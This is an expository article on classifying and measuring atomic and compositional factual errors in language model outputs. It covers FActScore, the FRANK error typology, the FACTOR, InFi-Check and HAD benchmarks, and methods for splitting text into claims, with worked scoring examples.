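# Atomic and Compositional Factual Errors in Language Model Outputs: How They Are Classified and Measured

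## What atomic and compositional claims are, and how factuality is scored

In research on language models, factuality is the extent to which the statements a model writes are true. Researchers usually measure it by cutting a text into small statements and checking each one separately. This works well for catching a wrong date or name, but it can miss a false connection between true facts. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has a population of about 14 million because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both facts are true, but the sentence is false because the mountain has no bearing on the size of the city. Someone who checks only the two facts will find no error.

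A *claim* is a statement in a model's output that someone can check and find true or false. An *atomic fact*, or atomic claim, states one piece of information, such as a relation or an attribute. Despite the name, an atomic fact can be false. A *compositional claim* joins two or more facts, and its truth depends on how the text joins them as well as on whether each is true.

Errors can also be atomic or compositional. In one atomic error, recorded in *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), PerplexityAI, a search engine that uses a language model, dated the fighter Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to November 2023, while Wikipedia gives November 2020. The sentence about Fuji and Tokyo is a compositional error, even though every fact in it is true.

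The line between atomic and compositional claims is partly a matter of choice. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, point out that the field has no agreed definition of an atomic fact, and ask how many facts there are in "The dog was brown and very tall". *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (2026) defines a proposition as elementary at a given level of analysis if it is evaluated as a single claim at that level, and requires the level to stay fixed when comparing texts. An evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as one claim before counting any.

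### Four ways of joining facts

The simplest way to combine claims is to give them the same subject. This can produce *entity merging*, in which true facts about different people or things are presented as facts about one. For example, Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, wrote a biography of Dick Hanley in which he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has two men of that name, a swimmer and an American football figure. Chiang and Lee show that the birth date belongs to the swimmer and the date of death to the football figure. Both dates are in Wikipedia, but the biography combines them into a man who never existed.

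A text can also state a relation between facts. Cause is the relation in the Fuji sentence, but order, condition and comparison behave alike:

- Order: Parliament declared the future Mary I of England illegitimate in the 1530s, and she became queen in 1553. A biography that puts the declaration after the accession has two real events the wrong way round.
- Condition: the number 2000 is divisible by 100, and 2000 was a leap year. "If a year is divisible by 100, it is a leap year" is false, as 1900 shows.
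- Comparison: a text can give the heights of Fuji (3,776 metres) and Mont Blanc (over 4,800 metres) correctly and go on to call Fuji the higher of the two.

An inference adds a conclusion that none of the facts contains. If a lamp stands to the left of a chair, and the chair to the left of a table, then the lamp stands to the left of the table. If the lamp and the table both stand to the left of the chair, the same conclusion does not follow, although both premises are true. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in models that take images as well as text, uses this structure to distinguish atomic claims from composed ones. One independent fact from the source is enough to decide an atomic claim, while a composed claim needs two. The study tests whether both are needed by removing each premise in turn and checking whether the justification still holds.

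The last way is to imply a connection by arrangement alone. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, describe a story in which Mike's violence comes first, and the breakup and Amy's outing with John come later. Moving the outing before the violence, without changing any statement, makes Amy seem to have provoked him, even though the word "because" is never used. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) gives a shorter example from health misinformation: "Shortly after the vaccine rollout, deaths increased."

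None of this trouble arises with a plain conjunction. "Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan and Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants" is true exactly when both halves are true. Logicians call such a connective truth-functional, meaning that the truth values of the parts settle the truth value of the whole. "Because" is not truth-functional. The linguistics textbook chapter in LibreTexts' *Because as a two place operator* defines it through an operator with three conditions:

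$$\text{CAUSE}(p,q) \text{ is true iff } p \text{ is true, } q \text{ is true, and } p \text{ being true causes } q \text{ to be true.}$$

Checking the atomic facts $p$ and $q$ does not test the causal condition. Other ways of joining facts also add a condition. A shared subject requires that both facts concern the same person, and an inference requires that the conclusion follow. Even a small word like "therefore" can add a condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Bach's argument that calling Jill English and therefore brave says more than that she is English and brave.

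In English, "and" can suggest an order of events, which logical conjunction does not. Blakemore, in *The Pragmatics of Sentential Coord. with And*, compares "He gave up semantics and felt much happier" with the same sentence with its halves exchanged, and most readers will understand a different story from each. The philosopher Paul Grice held that "and" means no more than logical conjunction and that the hearer infers the sequence. Wilson (1998), in *Pragmatics and time*, sets out an objection that goes back to Cohen. Someone complains that at parties either he gets drunk and nobody will talk to him, or nobody will talk to him and he gets drunk. If order made no difference to truth, the two alternatives would be the same and the complaint would be redundant, but it isn't. This dispute mostly affects how an evaluator labels a text that gives readers the wrong order of events, which is misleading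 on Grice's view but can be false on Cohen's.

### Decompose, then verify

Evaluators usually check a long text in three steps. They split it into atomic facts, find evidence for each fact in a *knowledge source* (the body of text used as the standard, such as Wikipedia), and judge whether the evidence supports the fact. The person or model that makes this judgment is the *verifier*. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes an automated pipeline in which a language model splits the text into facts one sentence at a time. A retriever then fetches the five most relevant Wikipedia passages for each fact, and a second model, given the fact and the passages, answers the question "True or False?".

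This form of the method began with FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. They wanted a unit smaller than the sentence because sentences are often only partly right. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Among FActScore's successors, SAFE searches the web for evidence and VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, according to *ElementCheck* (2026). FActScore is still used in 2026. Amatya, Setty and colleagues report it in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) when they try to reproduce an earlier training method, and *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) and *IUQ* (2026) use adapted versions.

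The score of one response $y$ is the share of its atomic facts that the knowledge source supports. With $\mathcal{A}_y$ for the list of atomic facts in $y$ and $\mathcal{C}$ for the knowledge source,

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{C} \text{ supports } a],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Suppose a model writes: "Mount Fuji, on the island of Honshu, is the highest mountain in Japan and last erupted in 1807. Because of the mountain, Tokyo, the country's capital, has about 14 million inhabitants." A typical split gives five claims.

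| Atomic fact | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|
| Mount Fuji is on Honshu. | Yes (1) |
| Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. | Yes (1) |
| Mount Fuji last erupted in 1807. | No (0); the last eruption began in 1707 |
| Tokyo is the capital of Japan. | Yes (1) |
| Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants. | Yes (1) |

The score is $4/5$, or 80%. The wrong date accounts for the whole of the missing 20%, and the absurd "because" costs nothing.

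A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over all prompts it answered. Each response counts equally, regardless of length. If one response has 4 of 5 facts supported (80%) and another has 15 of 30 (50%), the model scores 65%, although the source supports only 19 of the 35 facts (54%). Min and colleagues had people annotate biographies of 183 individuals in this way and reported scores of 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, using systems from 2022 and 2023.

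### What the score measures

FActScore measures precision, the share of a model's claims that are correct. Recall is the share of the facts the model should have included that it did include. Precision can be high when recall is low. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I in which the facts are right, but which never mentions how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A model can also raise its precision by saying little or declining to answer, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts alongside the score.

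Recall is harder to compute because somebody has to decide what belongs in a good answer. One option is a fixed budget of $K$ facts. If a response has $S$ supported claims, Amatya and colleagues define

$$R_K = \min(1, S/K)$$

and combine it with precision in a harmonic mean, F1@K. For the text about Fuji, with $K = 20$ (one of the two values they use), recall is $4/20 = 20\%$ and F1@20 is 32%, a long way below the precision of 80%. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object to budgets of this kind, since the proper number of facts depends on the question and one cannot read it off from what models happen to produce. They extract a list of reference facts from retrieved documents and count how many the response covers.

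Factuality, which is truth about the world, also differs from *faithfulness*, which is consistency with a given source. *Knowledge-Graph Based RAG System Evaluation Framework* (Dong et al., 2025), for instance, defines faithfulness as consistency between a response and the documents the system retrieved for it. A summary can be faithful to an article and still be false because the article is wrong.

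FActScore falls between a measure of faithfulness and one of factuality. Its name and use suggest factuality, but its formula depends only on whether $\mathcal{C}$ supports the fact. Min and colleagues chose this deliberately because they held that truthfulness should depend on a source that users trust. This causes a problem when the source contradicts itself, as in one of their examples. Wikipedia's text credited the producer Sajid Nadiadwala with various awards for directing the film *Kick*, but a Wikipedia table correctly listed only one. PerplexityAI repeated the claim of various awards, which was factually wrong even though the text supported it.

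### The assumptions

Min and colleagues say the formula makes sense only if there is no debate about whether the source supports a fact, all facts carry equal weight, and pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the pair meets these conditions reasonably well. Where two annotators labelled the same facts, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the model, so support is still sometimes debatable.

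Giving every claim equal weight is the assumption most open to criticism. In the table above, the capital of Japan counts as much as the date of an eruption. Jafari and colleagues instead have a model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience to the topic, and they weight recall by those ratings. Relevance also affects precision. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out claims that were true but irrelevant, precision on their benchmark fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gives long answers.

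Chiang and Lee argue that such metrics also make an assumption missing from the original list, that "as long as each claim is factual, the combination of those claims is factual." Zheng and colleagues similarly object that existing methods verify each claim independently and so ignore relations between claims. If a source entails a whole statement, it must entail every atomic fact in it, a consistency condition that *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) uses to test models. One failed atomic fact is therefore enough to refute the whole, but verifying every atomic fact does not establish the whole unless it is a plain conjunction of those facts. In the example, correcting the date of the eruption would raise the score to 100%, even though the text would still wrongly attribute Tokyo's population to a mountain.

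The harm from this assumption depends on which claims the splitter keeps. If it had kept the causal statement as a sixth claim, the verifier could have rejected it, and the score would have been $4/6$, or 67%. Some instructions do keep a relation whole. For example, the annotation guideline in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) treats "If X, Y" as one fact, which seems right, because a writer who asserts the conditional does not assert either half on its own. The splitting prompt in *FactReasoner* (2025) allows only claims that the paragraph explicitly states. This is a sensible guard against invented claims, but it also excludes implied connections, such as the false suggestion about Amy and Mike, so the verifier never checks them.

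Min and colleagues warned that FActScore may not suit human-written text with intentional or implicit deception, but a model wrote the Dick Hanley biography, and nobody intended it to deceive. Later work has targeted particular errors in how claims are combined, with D-FActScore for merged entities and the MontageLie benchmark for reordered events. Chiang and Lee left false causal claims like the one in the Fuji example to future research, and noted that earlier studies had not evaluated them either.

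## Choosing the error categories

An evaluator who wants to count atomic and compositional errors separately needs a list of error types before annotating any texts. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) created one for machine-written summaries of news articles in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, and later benchmarks have adopted it. Most earlier annotation labeled summaries only as factual or not factual, which tells developers little about what went wrong.

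### Errors inside and between propositions

The FRANK typology, named after its dataset, starts from the *semantic frame*, which in linguistics describes a single event, relation or state. A frame has a predicate, core participants, and circumstances such as time and place, and each of these parts has its own error type. Pagnoni and colleagues illustrate them with an article about the first Ebola vaccine, which the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved in 2019, after the 2014 outbreak. A summary in which the FDA rejects the vaccine contains a *predicate error*. A summary in which it approves a COVID-19 vaccine contains an *entity error*, a type that also covers swapped roles, such as a man biting a dog when the dog bit the man. Moving the approval to 2014 is a *circumstance error*.

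Two more types concern the connections between statements. In a *coreference error*, a pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing or to nothing. One example summary says "They say" without having mentioned anyone who could be speaking. In a *discourse link error*, the text connects statements wrongly, usually in time or cause, for instance by putting the clinical trials before the sequencing of the virus's DNA.

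The remaining types cover statements that nobody can check against the article. An *out-of-article error* adds information that is not in the article, such as "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." A *grammatical error* leaves a sentence too garbled to mean anything.

An error is therefore atomic if it falls within a single frame and compositional if it involves more than one. A frame is larger than an atomic fact, since a splitter would usually turn an event with a time and a place into two or three claims. This matters little in practice, because an error in any part of the frame leaves at least one false claim after splitting. The misdated approval is an atomic error, because "the FDA approved the vaccine in 2014" is false by itself and a verifier who checks single facts can reject it. This holds even though the summary has in a sense mixed up two true facts,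 since the article gives 2014 as the year of the outbreak.

FRANK has categories for only some compositional errors. A false comparison, such as the claim that Mount Fuji is higher than Mont Blanc, fits inside one frame, so an annotator would probably mark it as a predicate or entity error, even though checking it requires both mountains' heights. A conclusion that does not follow from the article would tend to be marked as an out-of-article error, because that category covers anything a reader cannot deduce from the article.

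Pagnoni and colleagues had crowd workers apply the list to 2,250 summaries. Three annotators judged whether each sentence was factual and, if not, chose one or more error types. The annotators found errors in 60% of the summaries. Entity errors accounted for 36%, out-of-article errors for 27%, circumstance errors for 13%, grammatical errors for 12%, predicate and coreference errors for 10% each, and discourse link errors for 3%. These shares overlap because a sentence can have several labels. Only about 1% of the errors fitted none of the types.

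The share of discourse errors was low in large part because the summaries were short. Those from CNN/DM averaged three sentences, and those from XSum had only one, which leaves hardly any room for an error between sentences. Within CNN/DM, the shares also depended on the system. Coreference errors made up 15% of the errors and link errors 5% for an older sequence-to-sequence model, compared with 33% and 4% for BART, a pretrained model. Pretraining had mainly reduced the errors within frames, so errors between frames made up more of those that remained. BART's larger share does not mean that it made more coreference errors, because only 24% of its summaries were faulty, compared with 75% for the older model.

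Classifying errors by type also revealed differences between automatic metrics. Pagnoni and colleagues left out one group of errors at a time and measured how much each metric's correlation with human judgment changed. FactCC, a classifier that predicts whether the article entails each sentence, was the best metric for errors inside the frame but nearly useless for discourse errors. DAE, which tests entailment on the grammatical links between words, was the best for discourse errors. Two metrics that generate and answer questions correlated negatively with discourse errors. FactCC and DAE would have seemed about equally weak from their overall correlations alone, which were 0.20 and 0.16.

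### Errors made to order

The same typology can serve as a recipe for making errors. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, used it to build FACTOR, a benchmark unrelated to FActScore. They take a true sentence $c^+$ from a corpus, together with the text $t$ that precedes it, and have the model InstructGPT write false versions. The language model under test is correct if, among the true sentence and three false ones, it gives the true one the highest average log-probability per token:

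$$c^{+} = \underset{c}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \frac{\log p(c \mid t)}{|c|},$$

where $|c|$ is the length of the sentence in tokens.

FACTOR uses the five error types that occur within or between frames. Muhlgay and colleagues illustrate all five with one sentence about a judge named Donne: "After completing his term, he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985." In the predicate version he declines the post, in the entity version he takes a different post, and in the circumstance version the year is 1987. The coreference version changes "he" to "she", and the link version changes "After" to "Before". Only the link version leaves every atomic fact intact, because Donne still completes his term and becomes Chief Justice in 1985, but in the wrong order. The coreference version is compositional in a weaker sense, since a checker needs the preceding sentence to know that "she" is wrong.

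Discourse errors, which are coreference and link errors, are rare in the finished benchmark. In samples sorted by annotators, they made up 7.6% of the false sentences based on Wikipedia, 4.6% of those based on news and 7.1% of those based on expert answers. Link errors are rare because they require a temporal or causal link word, which most sentences lack. Coreference errors are rare because most were filtered out. Muhlgay and colleagues kept a false sentence only if a language inference model classified it as contradicting the original, and at the standard threshold this filter removed 87.5% of the coreference candidates. It still removed 75% after they lowered the threshold. A FACTOR score therefore measures atomic errors almost entirely, even though two of the five error types are compositional.

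Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, give the compositional types more room. They keep all of FRANK's types except the grammatical one and test whether a model can find and name an error in a summary when it has the source document in front of it. Language models first write a summary of a news or Wikipedia article, and three models vote on whether the article supports each sentence. A further model then plants an error of a chosen type:

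- For errors inside the frame, it swaps one element for another from the same document, so that a shooting that killed 10 students and 2 teachers kills 2 students and 10 teachers. It may also turn a forecast into a fact, or shorten a phrase until it is wrong, as when "net revenue attributable to the parent company" becomes "net revenue".
- For coreference errors, it swaps pronouns or merges two sentences, giving one subject the actions of both. This is the closest that any of these schemes comes to the entity merging in the Dick Hanley biography.
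- For discourse link errors, it reverses a temporal or causal relation and leaves the events alone. In one source text, a Hollywood labour dispute ends and Disney then announces delays to its films; in the altered summary, the dispute ends after the announcement.
- For extrinsic errors (FRANK's out-of-article type), it adds a plausible detail that the document lacks, such as a man's fame as a swordsman.

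The resulting benchmark has 519 summaries, 252 of them without an error. The table shows how often each model named the right type, as a percentage. The first three are general models that were given one worked example in the prompt. The last, InFi-Checker-Llama, is a small open model that Bai and colleagues trained on 15,660 items from the same pipeline.

| Planted error | Summaries | GPT-4o | o3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | InFi-Checker-Llama |
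|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | 85 | 84.7 | 81.2 | 75.3 | 95.3 |
| Entity | 21 | 61.9 | 57.1 | 71.4 | 90.5 |
| Circumstance | 29 | 44.8 | 58.6 | 55.2 | 79.3 |
| Coreference | 64 | 75.0 | 56.3 | 15.6 | 95.3 |
| Discourse link | 30 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 86.7 |
| Extrinsic | 38 | 94.7 | 81.6 | 89.5 | 100.0 |
| None | 252 | 91.7 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 89.3 |

None of the general models scored above 30% on link errors, even with up to five examples in the prompt. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Thirty items is also a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's score of zero extends up to 11%.

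A model can fail on this measure by missing an error or by mislabeling it, and the confusion matrices that Bai and colleagues publish distinguish the two. DeepSeek-V3.2 did poorly on coreference errors mostly because it mislabeled them. It labeled 38 of the 64 as entity errors and missed only 11. Link errors were a more serious problem. GPT-4o marked 18 of the 30 summaries with link errors as error-free and mislabeled the errors in the other 12. Those 18 made up most of the 28 errors it missed out of 267 planted across all types.

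Pooling the error types hides this. If the only question is whether a summary contains an error, GPT-4o reaches a balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on faulty and on correct summaries) of 90%, and InFi-Checker-Llama reaches 94%. These scores don't show that GPT-4o missed 18 of the 30 reversed links while InFi-Checker-Llama missed only one.

InFi-Checker's lead comes partly from being tested on errors like those it was trained on, though. On a second test set, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 planted the errors, InFi-Checker-Llama still named 80% of the link errors. On FRANK, where the errors were made by summarization systems rather than planted, it named 14.5% of the link errors, and a sister model built on Qwen3-8B named 16.7%. The general models named between 0% and 7%. Bai and colleagues warn that this measure understates performance, because a summary in FRANK may contain several errors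 while a model tends to name just one. Even so, a reversed "after" in an otherwise correct summary seems much easier to name than the link errors that occur naturally.

### Recall errors and inference errors

FRANK and InFi-Check need a source document. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also covers questions that a model answers from memory. Seven of its eleven error types concern faithfulness to the instruction, the input or the rest of the output, and the other four concern truth about the world. A *factual recall error* is an atomic fact that the model recalled incorrectly. A *factual inference error* involves facts that are incomplete or misinterpreted. The other two truth-related types are invented entities and invented claims about real entities.

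The recall category clearly defines an atomic error. The inference category covers more than its name suggests. Its definition lists confusion between periods, people or events, omission of key details, and mistakes in the order of causes and effects. Mixing up two people with the same name requires no inference, and an omission is not a false combination of facts, although it can make the remaining facts misleading. Some bad reasoning may also fall outside this category, because HAD has another type, *contradiction within output content*, whose definition includes flawed reasoning.

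In practice, the number of facts involved separates recall errors from inference errors, because the criteria Xu and colleagues gave their annotators limit a recall error to a single atomic fact and require an inference error to involve more than one. One of their examples shows why such a rule is necessary. Asked "Where is Messi playing now?", a model answers Barcelona, a club he left in 2021. Since the answer used to be true, one could fairly call it a confusion of time periods, which counts as an inference error under the definition. Xu and colleagues list it as a recall error, which fits their criterion because only one fact is wrong. An evaluator who uses HAD should therefore read the inference count as a count of errors involving several facts, not of reasoning failures.

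The detection results support the same conclusion. HAD-14B, the detector that Xu and colleagues trained, correctly classified 89% of texts as containing an error or not. Yet it correctly identified only 32% of the recall errors and 17% of the inference errors, and often labeled the rest as correct. When Xu and colleagues supplied a relevant passage from Wikipedia, HAD-14B's F1 score rose from 26.9 to 52.2 on inference errors, but only from 35.9 to 37.8 on recall errors. A passage supplies facts but no reasoning, so HAD-14B had apparently missed many of the inference errors because it lacked the relevant facts. This reading is tentative because the test set has only 54 inference errors.

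Other schemes are less useful for classifying errors in how facts are combined. FAVA (Mishra and colleagues, 2024), a model that uses retrieved evidence to find and correct factual errors, distinguishes six types, according to Xu and colleagues. They match one of these, invented information, to their own category for fabricated entities. Surveys of hallucination, the field's usual word for false or unsupported output, divide errors more coarsely. Some separate *intrinsic* errors, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which cannot be confirmed from the source. Another classifies errors by whether the output conflicts with the input, with its own context or with known facts. Neither division has a compositional category, so the false "because" between Mount Fuji and the population of Tokyo would be in the same group as an invented date.

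### How the schemes line up

| Scheme | Categories | Atomic, compositional or neither |
|---|---|---|
| FRANK, FACTOR, InFi-Check | Predicate, entity, circumstance | Atomic |
| FRANK, FACTOR, InFi-Check | Coreference, discourse link | Compositional |
| FRANK, InFi-Check | Out of article (extrinsic) | Neither |
| FRANK | Grammatical | Neither |
| HAD | Factual recall | Atomic |
| HAD | Factual inference | Compositional, except for omitted details |
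| HAD | Contradiction within output content | Compositional where the reasoning is flawed, otherwise neither |
| HAD | Contradiction with input content, baseless information, information omission, fabricated entity, fictional attribution | Neither |
| HAD | Wrong task type, unmet task requirement, structural incoherence | Neither |
| FAVA | Invented information | Neither |
| Surveys | Intrinsic, extrinsic | Neither |
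| Surveys | Conflict with input, context or facts | Neither |

Many of the "neither" categories describe how a statement relates to the source rather than where the error is in the text. An out-of-article statement, for example, can be a made-up date or a made-up cause. FRANK puts both kinds of category in one list, so an annotator labeling an unsupported "because" has to choose between a link error and an out-of-article error even though both apply. Two separate labels would avoid this, one for whether the source contradicts the statement or doesn't mention it, and one for whether the error is in a single fact or in how the text joins several.

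The schemes can classify the same error very differently, as one of InFi-Check's planted errors shows. In the source text, a newspaper is the first to report some charges, and a district attorney does not answer requests for comment. The altered summary credits the report to "the San Antonio Express-News, who did not return requests for comment". Bai and colleagues label this a coreference error, which is compositional, because they made it by merging two sentences. Under FRANK's definitions, an annotator could equally call it an entity error, which is atomic, because one event has the wrong participant. In HAD it is a contradiction with the input, which is neither atomic nor compositional. If the same sentence had answered an open question with no source text, a HAD annotator would have had to choose between a recall error (one wrong fact) and an inference error (two parties confused).

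### Where annotators disagree

If experts can defend different labels for one sentence, ordinary annotators will presumably differ too. The usual measure of their agreement is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement one would expect if annotators chose labels at random in their usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

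Three lay readers can settle by majority vote whether a sentence is factual, but they agree much less on the type of error. Pagnoni and colleagues report a kappa of 0.58 for whether a sentence is factual, over 4,942 sentences. For the type of error, kappa drops to 0.39, and they calculated that figure only on sentences that all three annotators had judged not factual. The annotators had scored at least 85% in a qualification test and faced regular checks during the work. Their majority vote on whether a sentence was factual also closely matched an expert's judgment, with a kappa of 0.86 on 201 items.

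None of the papers gives an agreement score for each category. FRANK comes closest by breaking down the cases in which two annotators chose the same type and the third chose something else. For coreference errors, the third annotator saw no error in 69.7% of these cases. Pagnoni and colleagues explain that people who have just read the article tend to supply the missing antecedent without noticing its absence, and that annotators kept doing this even though the instructions explicitly described the situation.

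Annotators also often confused predicate errors with out-of-article errors, and to a lesser extent circumstance errors. The choice depends on whether the article contradicts the statement or merely fails to mention it, which people judge differently. Where two annotators saw a link error, the third sometimes chose a predicate or entity error, but where two saw a predicate error, the third did not choose a link error. This confusion is the most damaging for counts of compositional errors, because it changes whether an error is counted as atomic or compositional. There is also the least evidence about it, since FRANK contains so few link errors.

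The newer schemes have better figures, but on easier tasks. Two annotators for Xu and colleagues agreed on 80.6% of items, a raw percentage not corrected for chance. They judged whether each item fitted the type already assigned to it, which is easier than choosing one of eleven types. Only 66% of the items passed, although GPT-4o had already screened them. Annotators for Bai and colleagues checked 140 items in the same way and objected to two, both summaries that were supposed to be free of errors. Such results are good evidence that the planted errors match their labels, but they don't show whether two people would choose the same label if none had been assigned.

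### Matching the list to the task

Evaluators should first narrow the choice by the kind of text. A discourse category is almost no use for one-sentence summaries, where the entity and out-of-article types cover most errors, but longer summaries need the discourse types. Answers from memory have no source article, so HAD's factual categories suit them better, as long as the evaluator redefines the inference category by the number of facts involved.

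The choice of categories also depends on how the labels will be used. An editor fixes an entity or circumstance error by replacing a word or two, and a link error by changing or deleting the connective while keeping both facts. For a missing antecedent, the editor supplies a name, and for an out-of-article statement, the editor adds a source or deletes the statement. When two types lead to the same repair, as entity and circumstance errors usually do, separating them lowers agreement between annotators and has little benefit.

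The evidence is mixed on whether error types help when developers use the labels to train a detector. Bai and colleagues trained one version of their Qwen-based checker with error types and another on the same items with only "hallucinated" and "no error". On the yes-or-no task in FRANK, the typed version scored 80.8% and the binary one 72.0%. The typed version was also trained to give evidence, justifications and corrections, so the difference cannot be attributed to the types alone. Xu and colleagues made a closer comparison, because their binary model still had to mark the faulty words and correct them. The binary model did better than the typed model on one set of question-answering data (92.4% against 86.7% accuracy) and worse on another (an F1 of 60.2 against 66.8).

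Annotator agreement limits how fine the list of error types can be. It helps to have two people label the same few dozen texts independently, then merge the types they confuse. Merging predicate and circumstance errors is harmless when the goal is to separate atomic from compositional errors, since both are atomic, but merging link errors with predicate errors would erase that distinction. It is better to keep at least one category for false connections and give annotators a concrete test for it. They can read each fact by itself, and if every fact is true but the sentence is still false, the error is in how the text joins them.

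## Splitting a text into claims

After listing the error types, an evaluator has to split the text into claims. Annotators and verifiers check only these claims, so an error in how two of them relate is not counted.

Splitting a text into small claims makes errors easier to locate. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had a model grade the same biographies by sentence and by claim, using Wikipedia as the source. For biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims but only 46% of the sentences were graded correct. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 65% and 35%. Sentences contained about five claims on average, and one false claim can make the whole sentence wrong. Two grading models also agreed more often about claims (kappa between 0.78 and 0.84) than about sentences (0.63 to 0.70).

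Small claims also lose context. A larger claim keeps its context, but the whole claim counts as wrong if any part of it is wrong. The methods below balance these two problems differently.

### Five methods and one example

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates the problem with a short text about France. The first sentence, "France is located in Europe", is easy to handle. The next, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments", is harder because the figure applies to one year and one definition of the territory. Splitting it requires deciding what to do with both qualifiers.

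RefChecker, which Hu, Ru and colleagues introduced in 2024, represents each fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object. It turns the text into four triples. One places France in Europe, and another gives the population as 64.5 million without a year. The other two have "France's population of 64.5 million" as their subject, and one adds the year while the other adds the exclusion.

VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) keeps a statement together with the modifiers it needs, mainly time and place. It extracts two sentences, one about Europe and one with the population, the year and the exclusion.

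TriQua keeps the qualifiers with the statement but counts them separately. It writes the core of a statement as a *base triple* and adds each qualifier as a labeled value, such as "time: 2026". Qualifiers may modify only the base triple, never each other, and a detail that has nothing to do with the core assertion becomes a triple of its own. If a sentence about a film mentions when its star was born, for example, the birth date should be a separate fact. For scoring, the base triple is one *fact unit* and each qualifier is another, so a fact with $m$ qualifiers has $m+1$ units:

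$$\text{TriQuaScore} = \frac{\text{number of supported fact units}}{\text{number of all fact units}}$$

Repeated units count once. If a text says that Ronaldo won two trophies while playing for Corinthians, TriQua may attach the club to both trophies. That makes four units, but the club is repeated, so the denominator is three.

Suppose that the text about France is right except for the year, because 64.5 million is the figure for an earlier one. The three methods then give these scores:

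| Part of the text | RefChecker | VeriScore | TriQua |
|---|---|---|---|
| France is in Europe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Population of 64.5 million | 1 | 0 (one claim with both qualifiers) | 1 |
| Year 2026 | 0 | part of the population claim | 0 |
| Excluding overseas departments | 1 | part of the population claim | 1 |
| Score | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

RefChecker's score depends on how the verifier interprets the population triple, which lacks its year. If the verifier takes the triple to be about the present, it will reject the figure. It may also reject the triple about overseas departments, which repeats the figure, and the score would then drop to 1/4.

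Molecular Facts and Claimify focus on making each claim understandable by itself. Molecular Facts (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) splits the text first and then adds context in a separate step, using only enough words to identify the person or thing. For example, the claim "Dick Hanley was born in 1936" needs a phrase such as "the swimmer" to distinguish him from his namesake. Keeping the addition short is sensible because each added detail could also be wrong. But a method aimed at ambiguous names has little reason to restore a missing year to a claim about an unambiguous subject such as France.

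Claimify, by Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), extracts claims in several stages, which makes it slower and more expensive than a single prompt. They also propose testing whether the source text entails each claim, whether the claims together cover the text, and whether each claim makes sense alone. RefChecker's triples about France cover the text, but the population triple does not make sense alone because a reader cannot tell which year it refers to.

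A splitter can do well on one of these tests and worse on another. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger had two models judge claims extracted from 200 GPT-4 answers on subjects such as virology and psychology. The judges rated 98% to 99% of TriQua's claims as entailed by the source, compared with 96% to 97% of VeriScore's and 91% to 93% of RefChecker's. VeriScore had the highest share of self-contained claims, at 97% to 98%, compared with 94% to 95% for TriQua. Manual inspection suggested that VeriScore sometimes made claims self-contained by adding information that was not in the source. The judges' instructions allowed a claim to omit a date or place, so the entailment figures don't reflect omissions like the missing year in RefChecker's triple.

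### When partial credit makes sense

Whether the text about France should score 3/4 or 1/2 depends on what remains when the wrong year is removed. If a model writes that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1904, the year is wrong (it was 1903), but it is reasonable to give credit for the claim that she won the prize, because that claim is true without the year.

"France has a population of 64.5 million" has no definite truth value without a date. If it means that France had this population at some time, it is almost uninformative, because a growing population passes through every figure below its current one. If it refers to the present, the score depends on when the evaluator runs the test. The text gives the year as 2026, and the figure is false for that year, so TriQua's extra credit does not correspond to anything the text got right.

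TriQua's verifier checks the core together with its qualifiers and lists every component that the evidence fails to support. This doesn't settle which component is wrong. If the source gives 64.5 million for an earlier year and a higher number for 2026, an editor could correct either the year or the number. The score is 3/4 if the verifier flags one of them and 1/2 if it flags both. The error type also depends on which is flagged, because in FRANK's categories a wrong year is a circumstance error and a wrong number would more naturally be an entity error.

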